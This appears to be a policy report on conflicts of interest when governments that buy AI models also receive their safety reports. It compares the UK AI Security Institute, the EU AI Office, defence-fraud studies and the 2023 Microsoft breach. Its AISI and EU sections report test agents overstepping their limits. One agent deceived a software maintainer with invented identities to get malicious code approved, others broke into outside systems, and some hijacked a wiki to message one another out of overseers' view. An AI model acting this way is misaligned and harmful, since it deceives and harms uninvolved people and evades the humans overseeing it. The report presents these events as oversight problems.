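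| Procurement integrity law | Officials with key roles in an award above $10 million may not accept pay from the winner for a year | Officials who test models or read incident reports but award no contracts |

The last rule covers prototype agreements like the Pentagon's 2025 awards, so an official who chose OpenAI for its award could not take a paid job at the company for a year. The law is less strict with people who assess models. A tester who had judged one of OpenAI's models safe could start there the following week, as long as the tester had stopped working on the company's models when job talks began.

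The one-year ban on lobbying, often called a cooling-off period, still lets former officials advise others on how to approach their old agency. *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, by the watchdog group POGO, gives the example of Robert Khuzami, former enforcement chief of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. He could not appear before the SEC for his new firm's clients for a year, but he could tell his colleagues how to approach it. A former CAISI official could similarly tell a developer which test results alarm the centre's staff and how they word their findings. President Biden's ethics pledge had restricted some of this help by senior appointees, but President Trump revoked the pledge on his first day back in office.

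Section 208 also applies to special government employees and to reserve officers on active duty for training. However, the law makes it easier to excuse outside experts on advisory committees. An ordinary waiver requires an official to judge that the financial interest is too small to matter. For a special government employee on an advisory committee, the appointing official need only certify that the government's need for that person outweighs the potential conflict, which is easier to argue the more valuable the person's inside knowledge is.

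### Do officials go easy on future employers?

Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, from October 2026, followed 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. This counts against the idea that officials routinely use these posts to break into the industry. But an official who returned to a former employer in the technology industry, as Barbaccia did, would also be continuing an existing career. Chief AI officers mainly manage their own agencies' use of AI, and the study doesn't describe how they treated companies while in office.

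Better evidence on conduct comes from the SEC, whose lawyers often leave for firms that defend companies against it. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) tested two opposing predictions. Lawyers who hope for a private job might go easy on potential employers to win favour, or they might be tougher because a record of hard cases shows employers their skill.

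deHaan, Koh and colleagues studied 336 SEC lawyers and 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally. The 2014 version of their paper, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, reported that 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms and 58% were still at the SEC when data collection ended.

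The lawyers who left for private firms had been no softer on average, and in cases that involved damages they had won larger amounts. The pattern was clearer for those who joined firms specialising in SEC defence, where the temptation to go easy should have been greatest. Moving from the middle of the specialisation scale to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, and with a likelihood of criminal proceedings that was 6.8% higher and of charges against the chief executive that was 7.4% higher. The result held after controlling for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving, which is some evidence against the explanation that the best lawyers both won more and got better offers. In a smaller sample of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, lawyers who had come from private firms were neither softer nor tougher than their colleagues.

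Enforcement was weaker on some measures, however, among Washington-based lawyers who went to specialist firms and among lawyers who joined firms with many former SEC staff. In both cases, a lawyer's contacts may be worth as much as skill in court.

The study's biggest gap is that it includes only cases the SEC decided to bring. If a lawyer dropped an investigation early as a favour to a future employer, the case would not be in the data. The researchers looked for indirect signs of this by examining cases with heavy media coverage, which are harder to drop, and found no difference. An investigator for POGO told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached court (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*). Four years after the study, *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still described the research on departing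 SEC staff as inconclusive.

That gap matters even more for AI safety reports, because the most likely failure is that an office reads a report and does nothing, which corresponds to the stage the SEC study could not observe. AI testers also have fewer potential employers than lawyers, who can apply to dozens of other firms after antagonising one, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

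Even so, the distinction between skill and contacts probably applies to AI. A developer that hires a CAISI tester for its safety team wants someone who can find dangerous behaviour, and testers can best prove that ability by finding such behaviour. A political adviser may be worth hiring for their contacts. If the SEC results also hold for AI, strict career rules are more urgent for advisers and senior officials than for testers.

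### Capture against expertise

Dardari (2026) argues in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* that the industry uses these moves to get what it wants, from lax regulation to lucrative contracts. This kind of capture could happen without anyone breaking a rule. Officials who spent years at a developer may share its view of which risks are serious, and may trust a former colleague's explanation of an incident more readily than a stranger's.

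The opposing argument is that the government needs people who can understand the reports. In a capability report, a developer might say that its model completed most steps of a simulated attack on a company network. To judge that result, a reader must know whether the test was realistic, whether the model had enough time and tools, and whether a small improvement would let it finish the attack. People learn to judge this mainly by building and testing such models. Paul Christiano, one of CAISI's best-known specialists, worked at OpenAI and ran a research nonprofit before he joined the government. A ban on hiring anyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude people like him, and a long ban on joining developers afterwards would make the government's lower salaries harder to accept.

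A made-up example helps compare the two arguments. Suppose ten reports describe a real danger. An office without specialists recognises four of them and acts on all four, while an office full of former developer staff recognises nine. The second office would have to let companies off in more than five of those nine cases before it protected the public less than the first. But this count treats all ten dangers as equal, and officials would be most tempted to help when a report could do a company the most damage. Two lenient decisions in such cases might outweigh several correct decisions on minor problems.

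The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 gives some support to both sides. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes how influence over AI policy was passing from Sacks and Krishnan, both from Silicon Valley, to officials such as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose careers were in finance. Officials with no background at a developer acted within a day, as the capture argument would predict. They also cut off every customer's access to two models over a flaw that proved narrow, which specialists might have recognised sooner. The comparison is imperfect because Krishnan was still at the White House, and Lutnick and Bessent may have been tougher because of Anthropic's quarrel with the administration.

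A study like the one on the SEC could help show whether testers' job prospects affect their ratings. Researchers would compare how testers rated the models of companies they later joined with how colleagues rated the same models, and would include reports that nobody acted on. They would need access to CAISI's unpublished findings, and CAISI has had so few staff that a clear result might take years.

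## The United Kingdom and the European Union: recipients with different powers and ties

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about eight times the budget of CAISI, the American testing centre, and still publishes findings, which CAISI stopped doing in June 2026. But AISI has no legal power over developers. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to fine a developer or order a model off the market. Neither body serves a government known to rely on American models as heavily as the Pentagon does, so their responses to safety reports help show how much that reliance matters.

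### What AISI receives from developers

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also promotes the British AI industry. Developers voluntarily let it test their models. In July 2026, AI Minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had given AISI access to their recent core models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law.

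AISI can switch off a developer's filters against hacking to find out what the underlying model can do. However, voluntary testing doesn't oblige a developer to tell AISI about an accident in the developer's own laboratory.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes individual studies and a broader report on trends in AI. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* explains that AISI also passes findings to companies and national security officials in its daily work. The public therefore sees only part of what AISI learns. AISI works with the companies to inform governments about risks and to help developers make their systems more secure, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. AISI's staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

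### Agreements with three developers

Since 2025 DSIT has signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three companies. ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* reports that the government signed the first as it changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name. The table also draws on Jackson's *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US & China* (2025) and the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*.

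| Developer | Date and signatories | Use and promotion of AI | Security work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025, DSIT | Explore how Claude could improve public services; use Anthropic's data to study AI's effect on jobs | Research and evaluation with AISI |
| OpenAI | July 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle and Sam Altman | Look for uses in government and business; explore new data centres | Possible new programme for sharing technical information with AISI |
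| Google DeepMind | December 2025, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall and Demis Hassabis | Give British scientists priority access to its models for science | More information for AISI |

The Anthropic and OpenAI agreements are not legally binding, and OpenAI's leaves the government free to buy from any supplier. Purchases from both companies followed. In October 2025 the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT Enterprise for about 2,500 civil servants, and in January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, its public website. OpenAI also announced plans for a British data-centre project in September 2025.

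Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* describes the worry that regulators who depend on OpenAI's tools will favour the company in policy decisions. The known purchases are too small to create much dependence. The agreements create a more immediate conflict of interest, because the department that wants the companies' investment and help with public services also runs the office that tests their models. Washington at least separates buying from testing, since the Pentagon buys from the companies and the Commerce Department's CAISI tests their models.

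AISI has its own reasons to stay on good terms with developers. It signed a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind that covers shared data and joint publications, according to the institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. If AISI offended a developer, Britain could keep using the company's chatbot but might lose early access to its next model. In the earlier formula, *L* would then be the loss of information rather than of a service.

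### Two former ministers

As Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak launched AISI in 2023. His appointment as a paid senior adviser to Anthropic became public in October 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then reviewed former ministers' jobs, found no sign that he had made decisions in office in the hope of getting the role. Its *Advice Letter* (2025) records that he had met Anthropic only once as Prime Minister, at a round table with other companies, though he may also have had contact with the company at large events. He said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

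The committee still saw a risk that Anthropic would gain unfair influence or access to information. It told Sunak not to lobby the British government for the company, advise it on government contracts or start any contact with officials on its behalf. Those limits lasted two years from his last day in office in July 2024, so they expired in July 2026, about nine months after the appointment became public. The ban on using privileged information has no end date, and as a Member of Parliament he faces a separate ban on paid lobbying.

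The two-year limits did not affect George Osborne, a former chancellor who left office in 2016 and joined OpenAI in December 2025 to lead its work with governments around the world. His knowledge of government was old by then, but his contacts may still have been useful. Nothing public suggests that either man has tried to influence AISI's tests.

### AISI publishes findings about its partners' models

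On July 28, 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had set AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and left them connected to the real internet. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations without permission.

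In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and later found no evidence of real-world harm.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI published its findings on August 4, a week after the alert. AISI named both developers and attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's figures imply that agents misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). This comparison is rough because the runs were not independent. Some agents reused accounts and material that earlier ones had left behind.

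Anthropic is very unlikely to have welcomed this. Only five weeks after the US government lifted its export controls on Mythos 5, a partner of the company reported that the model had deceived strangers to get malicious code approved.

There is no public sign that a company or minister delayed or softened the report. The report does stress facts that help the developers. AISI had turned off the hacking filters, and an error in some of its instructions made agents think they could not solve the challenge without going beyond their task. But in stating these facts, AISI also admitted its own mistakes, which it would have had reason to play down if it were trying to protect its reputation.

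The case is still an easier test of AISI's independence than it looks. The agents had left traces on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and AISI had to warn people the agents had contacted, so the incident could have become public anyway. AISI would face a harder test if only it and the developer knew about a dangerous ability shortly before the model's planned release.

AISI responded by tightening its own internet controls and monitoring, and it planned an outside review by METR. It could not order Anthropic to change Mythos 5 or restrict its use.

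### The European duty to report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires these providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay".

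Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, and serious damage to property or the environment. That threshold is far lower than SB 53's for catastrophic harm, but it is vague because the law doesn't define how much property damage counts as serious.

Under a voluntary code of practice, providers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. X, the social network linked to xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, reports should eventually cover any failure of the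 provider's safeguards and relevant patterns in its monitoring, including near misses. An official could learn much more from such a report than from California's "short and plain statement".

The reporting duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, or have a model withdrawn. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's sales stayed at their third-quarter rate for a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. That is ten times the ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon award and 2,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

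The European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers rather than fines, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can use its formal powers if talks are not enough.

### What OpenAI reported, and what Brussels did

OpenAI reported the July break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office. According to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it did not file a formal report about a separate incident in May, when its agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry. Outside researchers revealed that incident in September and alleged that the agents had looked for a security flaw to exploit. OpenAI said that it could not confirm the allegation and that the agents had done harmless tasks and collected public information.

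Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third case to the Commission. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying on September 7 that the Commission had received an incident report from the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, described this as a report about the wiki, but Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported that case. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report.

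Lawyers also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the break-in probably falls outside the duty because the EU AI Act exempts the testing of models before they reach the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI did have to report it, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. The question is harder to settle because only one of the two models behind the break-in was on the market.

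The Commission's public response began slowly. On July 30, Soares quoted a group representing small technology companies, which called Europe's reaction to the break-in "silence". The next day, officials said they were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In August, the Commission used its new powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about their security and safety practices (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

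By October the Commission was investigating both companies, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). The Anthropic case concerned a model that had entered the systems of three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, officials wanted to know whether the developers tested their models in environments the models could not break out of.

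The Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal proceedings could begin that month. More than four months after OpenAI's public disclosure about Hugging Face, no fine or order to change a model had followed.

Several things other than favouritism could explain the delay. The Commission's power to compel answers was new, the exemption for testing might defeat its case, and the AI Office had few specialists. Soares reports that the office had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

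Pressure from Washington is another possible explanation. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". European officials who want to punish an American developer therefore have to consider the risk to trade, even if they don't use its models. There is no public evidence that this concern has delayed the AI cases.

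### Mistral and the French state

The European developer Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, has close ties to the French government. The state investment bank Bpifrance is a shareholder, and in January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement giving the military access to Mistral's models.

Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022, advised Mistral from its founding and held shares in it. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which European executives warned that the draft AI Act would harm Europe's competitiveness. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed governing the most general models through codes of conduct, initially without penalties, instead of binding rules.

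France's position suited Mistral, but O may not have been the reason for it. President Macron openly wanted European AI companies that could compete with American ones, and Germany and Italy shared France's position although neither had a former minister at Mistral. French ethics rules also subject former ministers' private work to review for three years after they leave office, which in O's case covered the whole negotiation. If his contacts helped, Mistral still did not get everything it could have wanted. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on binding duties for the most capable models, including incident reporting, although the high computing threshold probably exempted Mistral's models at the time.

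A state with an interest in a developer can therefore weaken a reporting duty by arguing for a narrower law. Once the law is in force, France has less influence. If a Mistral model with systemic risk caused a serious incident, the company would have to report it to the AI Office in Brussels, and the French defence ministry could not decide whether to fine the company. The separation is incomplete because the Commission also wants a strong European AI industry, and the AI Office works on innovation as well as enforcement.

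Military use is the larger gap, because the Act does not cover AI systems meant exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026) argues that this exemption leaves a "double blind spot". If a version of a Mistral model made only for the French army failed dangerously, the AI Office might have no right to be told. Any report would probably go to the ministry that had chosen the model.

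### Less dependence, and how much influence?

| | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary cooperation | Law, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Strongest response to a finding | Publish it or advise ministers | Fine the developer or have the model withdrawn |
| What it could lose by acting | Early access to models, joint research | American goodwill on trade |
| What outsiders learned about the summer's incidents | Which models misbehaved, how often and how | Whether a report had arrived, but not its contents |

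The UK's AISI appears to get better access because developers regard it as a partner. In July 2026 it was running Mythos 5 with the filters off. The EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before getting it in June, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU didn't buy much and had no enforceable powers at the time, so it could do little but wait. British officials learned more, but only about models that companies agreed to let them test.

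The new powers changed the EU's position without making it a bigger customer. When the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered proved inadequate, the AI Office could demand more and threaten a fine for incomplete answers. Its leverage comes from the size of the European market, which matters more to developers than most government contracts do. This suggests that a recipient that buys very little can still have influence if the law lets it restrict sales to everyone else.

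It is less clear that the Commission acts more freely because it buys little. It sent formal requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas the US government's dealings with the two companies reflected its contracts and quarrels with them. But the Commission has not yet done anything that would harm either company much. By contrast, the US Commerce Department, part of a government that wanted to use Anthropic's models, restricted two of them about a day after hearing of a flaw. The Commission's caution may reflect fair procedure, which the US government largely skipped in June, or fear of a trade dispute. A formal case against an American developer would make the two explanations easier to tell apart, especially if Trump responded with tariffs.

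## Earlier evidence: how the US government treated defence and cloud suppliers it depended on

The US military relied on a small group of large suppliers long before it bought AI models, and some of those suppliers defrauded it. There have been enough fraud cases for economists to measure how the government responded, but there are still too few AI incidents to do the same. A closer parallel is a 2023 cloud computing case, in which hackers read officials' email through a flaw at Microsoft. The government was Microsoft's customer and a victim of the hack, and it also investigated what happened.

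### Lighter penalties for the largest contractors

*Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) studied companies that the press had linked to fraud in military purchasing. The press reports covered investigations, indictments and suspensions (temporary bans on new government contracts). The study counted a company as influential if it ranked among the 100 largest defence contractors.

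The researchers first looked at share prices. A share's abnormal return is the part of its price change that the wider market does not explain. If the market rises 1% on the day of a fraud report and a contractor's shares fall 2%, the abnormal return is roughly −3%. Abnormal returns after fraud reports were negative on average, but the losses were significantly smaller for the top 100, even after controlling for company size, the characteristics of the fraud and whether the company had offended before.

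Karpoff and colleagues then tracked the companies' government revenue. Contractors outside the top 100 lost market value and later lost government business, and their losses were related to how much of their revenue came from government contracts. For the top 100, the changes in share value and government revenue were negligible. The researchers concluded that influential contractors are penalised lightly.

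The Pentagon's need for these companies could explain the result, but highly ranked contractors also tend to have lobbyists, good lawyers and large workforces. Jonas Heese's *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission was less likely to take action over misleading accounts against large employers, after controlling for company size and political contributions, among other things. A government may therefore protect a company because voters work there, even if it buys nothing from it. Press coverage could also distort the comparison, since newspapers may report a famous contractor's minor troubles but notice a small firm only when the fraud is serious. Controlling for the fraud's characteristics reduces this problem but may not remove it.

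Figures from the 1980s suggest that large contractors avoided bans more often than they avoided investigations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Defense Procurement Fraud* (1986) that the Justice Department's defence fraud unit had received 486 cases for advice or a decision on prosecution. Of these, 156 (32%) involved top-100 contractors. But Riley's *A Billion Dollar Boondoggle* cites a newspaper count which found that none of the 594 suspensions and longer bans in force on March 10, 1987 applied to a top-100 contractor.

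A count taken on one day misses short suspensions, and the two figures cover different sets of cases. Officials also had a legitimate reason not to ban a supplier. The rules allowed a ban only to protect the government, never to punish a company, and banning the sole maker of a needed weapon could leave the government worse off.

### What agencies did after a whistleblower's report

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting*, studied lawsuits filed under the False Claims Act. The Act lets a person who knows that a company is defrauding the government sue on the government's behalf and receive up to 30% of the money recovered. These filings are closer to a safety notification because they give the agency new information before anyone has established whether the allegation is true. The researchers obtained the filings through public-records requests, so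 their data did not depend on newspaper coverage.

The researchers analysed 296 allegations from 2000 to 2012 and followed the accused companies' contracts over the four years around each filing. Because the allegations came at different times, the researchers could compare changes at newly accused companies with changes elsewhere over the same period.

Agencies did not reduce the total value of their contracts with accused companies, but they replaced about 14% of their cost-plus contracts, which are harder to monitor, with fixed-price ones. If a job that should cost $100 million ends up costing $120 million, an agency with a cost-plus contract pays the full $120 million plus a profit margin, so a dishonest supplier can gain by inflating its costs. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier bears the extra $20 million. If the investigation ended in a settlement, agencies cut the value of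 their contracts by about 15%.

This agrees only partly with the 1999 study. Agencies kept buying, but they protected themselves while the facts were uncertain and bought somewhat less after a case was settled. Dependence may not be why they kept buying, since the government eventually declines to prosecute most of these cases. The averages also don't show whether agencies were gentler with suppliers they could not replace. *Contractor default* (Ferris, Hanousek and Houston, 2022) found that suppliers that failed to deliver also tended to receive smaller contracts afterwards. Those suppliers increased their political contributions, especially to candidates for Congress, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to soften the punishment.

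If agencies treat AI developers the same way, they would respond to a worrying capability report with stricter contract terms, such as access to logs or more testing, well before they cut purchases. Those terms would protect the agencies more than the public.

A separate regulator may also be influenced by the buyer's choices. In *Unraveling the Impact of Distributed Government Authority*, Abdurakhmonov, Yu and Shi (2026) found that the federal workplace-safety regulator used its discretion to check on Pentagon contractors less often when they had fixed-price contracts and more often when they had cost-plus contracts. Their explanation is that fixed budgets and extensive vetting before an award ease the regulator's worries about a contractor. A civilian AI office could similarly assume that a model is safe because the Pentagon has approved it for classified systems.

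GAO reported in 2019 that Pentagon contracting officials might lack easy access to suppliers' workplace-safety records, so they could miss the chance to consider safety before awarding contracts. Officials who seem indifferent to a supplier's record may therefore sometimes be unaware of it.

Fines seem to have done little to change defence contractors' behaviour. *Fraud in the DoD* (McLaughlin and Rowe, 2019), a master's-level thesis by two Air Force investigators, collected 511 fraud cases involving 96 contractors and $13.5 billion in fines between 1995 and 2018. It found little or no relationship between the fines and later fraud. The ten largest contractors had paid $7.4 billion in penalties since 1995, equal to 4.8% of their Pentagon awards in 2018, or about 0.2% of those awards per year over the 24 years. Such penalties may be too small to deter fraud, whether or not officials set them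 low to protect a supplier.

### Microsoft's stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The main account of the intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel in the Department of Homeland Security that investigated major cyber incidents.

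The hackers had stolen a signing key, which Microsoft's systems used to certify that a user had logged in. Anyone who held the key could forge that certificate. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire it in March 2021. A second flaw allowed certificates signed with the consumer key to open business and government accounts.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
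| June 15–16, 2023 | The State Department notices the intrusion and alerts Microsoft |
| June 23, 2023 | Microsoft tells the Commerce Department that hackers have also entered its systems |
| July 11, 2023 | Microsoft discloses the intrusion publicly |
| September 6, 2023 | Microsoft publishes a probable explanation of how the hackers obtained the key |
| November 2023 | Microsoft acknowledges to the board that the explanation was inaccurate |
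| March 12, 2024 | Microsoft corrects it publicly |
| April 2, 2024 | Homeland Security publishes the board's report |
| January 20, 2025 | Homeland Security dismisses the board's members |

The first week supports the idea that exposed customers are vigilant. The State Department caught the hackers because its staff had written their own alert, using a log of who had opened which mailbox items. But Microsoft supplied that log only with a premium licence, which the Commerce Department did not have. Microsoft switched on the logging for Commerce after the attack, but it could record only new activity, so Commerce never got a complete picture of what it had lost. Microsoft first told Commerce that the hackers had taken data on June 21, and later logs showed that they had been inside since June 6.

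Microsoft was also slow to contact the government's cyber defence agency because it was reluctant to share data until it was more certain of the cause. An AI developer that doesn't yet understand a model's behaviour might hesitate for the same reason.

### Customers who published the criticism

Eight of the board's twelve members represented federal bodies, including the Pentagon, the NSA and the White House budget office. The Pentagon's member was its chief information officer, a senior official at one of Microsoft's largest customers. None of the four outside members worked for Microsoft or its main cloud competitors.

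The board still judged Microsoft very harshly, concluding that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that the company's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, although the board learned about these partly from Google, Amazon and Oracle, which had reason to present themselves well. The board also criticised Microsoft for leaving its mistaken explanation uncorrected for six months. Microsoft had said the errors were "not material" and announced a correction only after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

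The board made 25 recommendations, none of which told agencies to buy less from Microsoft. It advised Microsoft to consider pausing new cloud features until it had substantially improved security. It asked the cyber defence agency to check major providers' practices every year and publish the results, including the names of companies that refused to answer. It also suggested contract terms that would require cloud providers to report suspected attacks by foreign states.

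In the earlier formula, the government's exposure (*E*) was large because the hackers had read its officials' email. Publishing a critical report interrupted no service, so the lost operations (*L*) were zero. Abandoning Microsoft would have meant moving whole departments' email and documents to another company. The case is therefore good evidence that a dependent government will criticise a supplier in public, but it gives little reason to expect the government to stop using the supplier's product.

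### What changed at Microsoft, and what agencies kept buying

Microsoft had cancelled the stolen key and fixed the second flaw by July 3, 2023. In November it began a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, and it also changed its security leadership. By the time the board reported, Microsoft had stopped reserving detailed logs for customers who paid extra. In May 2024 it said it would tie part of senior executives' pay to progress on security. Joyce (2024), who represented the NSA on the board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen the company make a significant effort to improve.

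It is hard to tell how much the government contributed to these changes. Microsoft had announced its programme five months before the report and, with more than a billion customers, had its own reasons to repair its reputation. The correction of March 2024 is the clearest effect, because Microsoft made it after the board asked questions and had not treated the matter as urgent.

Federal agencies kept buying from Microsoft. The company kept its share of the Pentagon's 2022 cloud contract, and in September 2025 the General Services Administration signed a government-wide agreement for discounted Microsoft software and cloud services. Dependence on Microsoft is a likely reason, but officials could also have judged that staying with a supplier under pressure to improve was better than switching hurriedly to a rival with its own flaws.

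### The end of the board

On January 20, 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed every member of the department's advisory committees. In a memo, the acting secretary said this would stop "the misuse of resources" and put national security first, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025).

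The board had just begun to investigate Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. Nine days later, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) published a letter complaining that the dismissals had significantly affected that investigation. Katie Moussouris, a former board member and the security expert whom Anthropic later consulted about Fable 5, told Axios that new members would probably have to start from scratch (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025).

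There is little reason to think the administration was protecting Microsoft. The memo covered all the department's committees, including ones on unrelated subjects, and came more than nine months after the Microsoft report. But a memo was enough to remove the people who had written the government's most critical public assessment of a major supplier. An executive order had created the board, so the president's appointees could dismiss its members without asking Congress. CAISI, the AI testing centre, has the same weakness.

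### How far the comparison carries

Fraud and security failures are easier to establish than a dangerous capability. Investigators can compare a false invoice with the real costs, and nobody disputed that hackers had read the Commerce Secretary's email. Even so, after investigating 46 hypotheses, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had stolen the key when the board finished its work. A capability report predicts what someone might do with a model, so officials who would rather not act can always call it unproven. If agencies rarely cut purchases over an allegation that investigators can check, they are even less likely to cut them over a forecast. AI incident reports are more like the Microsoft case, since investigators can often reconstruct from logs what a model did.

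Competition makes AI developers easier to punish than the largest weapons makers. The Pentagon may have only one supplier of a particular submarine or aircraft, but several companies sell it capable language models. It said it had moved most of its AI work off Anthropic's models within months. *Antitrust Enforcement*, a working paper by Brogaard and colleagues, estimates that when the government sued some contractors for antitrust violations, other suppliers in the same markets received about 10% more government contracts, suggesting similar flexibility elsewhere. Microsoft falls between the AI developers and the weapons makers. It has large competitors, but an agency that has organised its daily work around one company's software cannot switch quickly.

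Losing government business would hurt AI developers much less than it hurt the small contractors in the 1999 study. If agencies cut their purchases from Anthropic by 15%, as they did with contractors that settled fraud cases, the company would lose less than 0.15% of its revenue.

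## Proposals to separate the office that receives reports from the office that buys

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would create a civilian regulator for the most powerful AI models. Developers could then send safety reports somewhere other than the Pentagon, which buys the models and is responsible for building the administration's planned reporting system. But all three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, so its head would still answer to the president whose agencies use the models. Other proposals keep the same recipient but change who else sees a report, or what happens if the recipient does nothing.

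### Three bills, one department

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first developed with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican sponsor, is still a discussion draft. It would include mandatory incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. The table is based on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An independent verification organisation is a private body that checks developers under a government licence.

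| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New, in the Commerce Department | The same | The same |
| Who examines models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Federal approval | Government safety standards |
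| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary |

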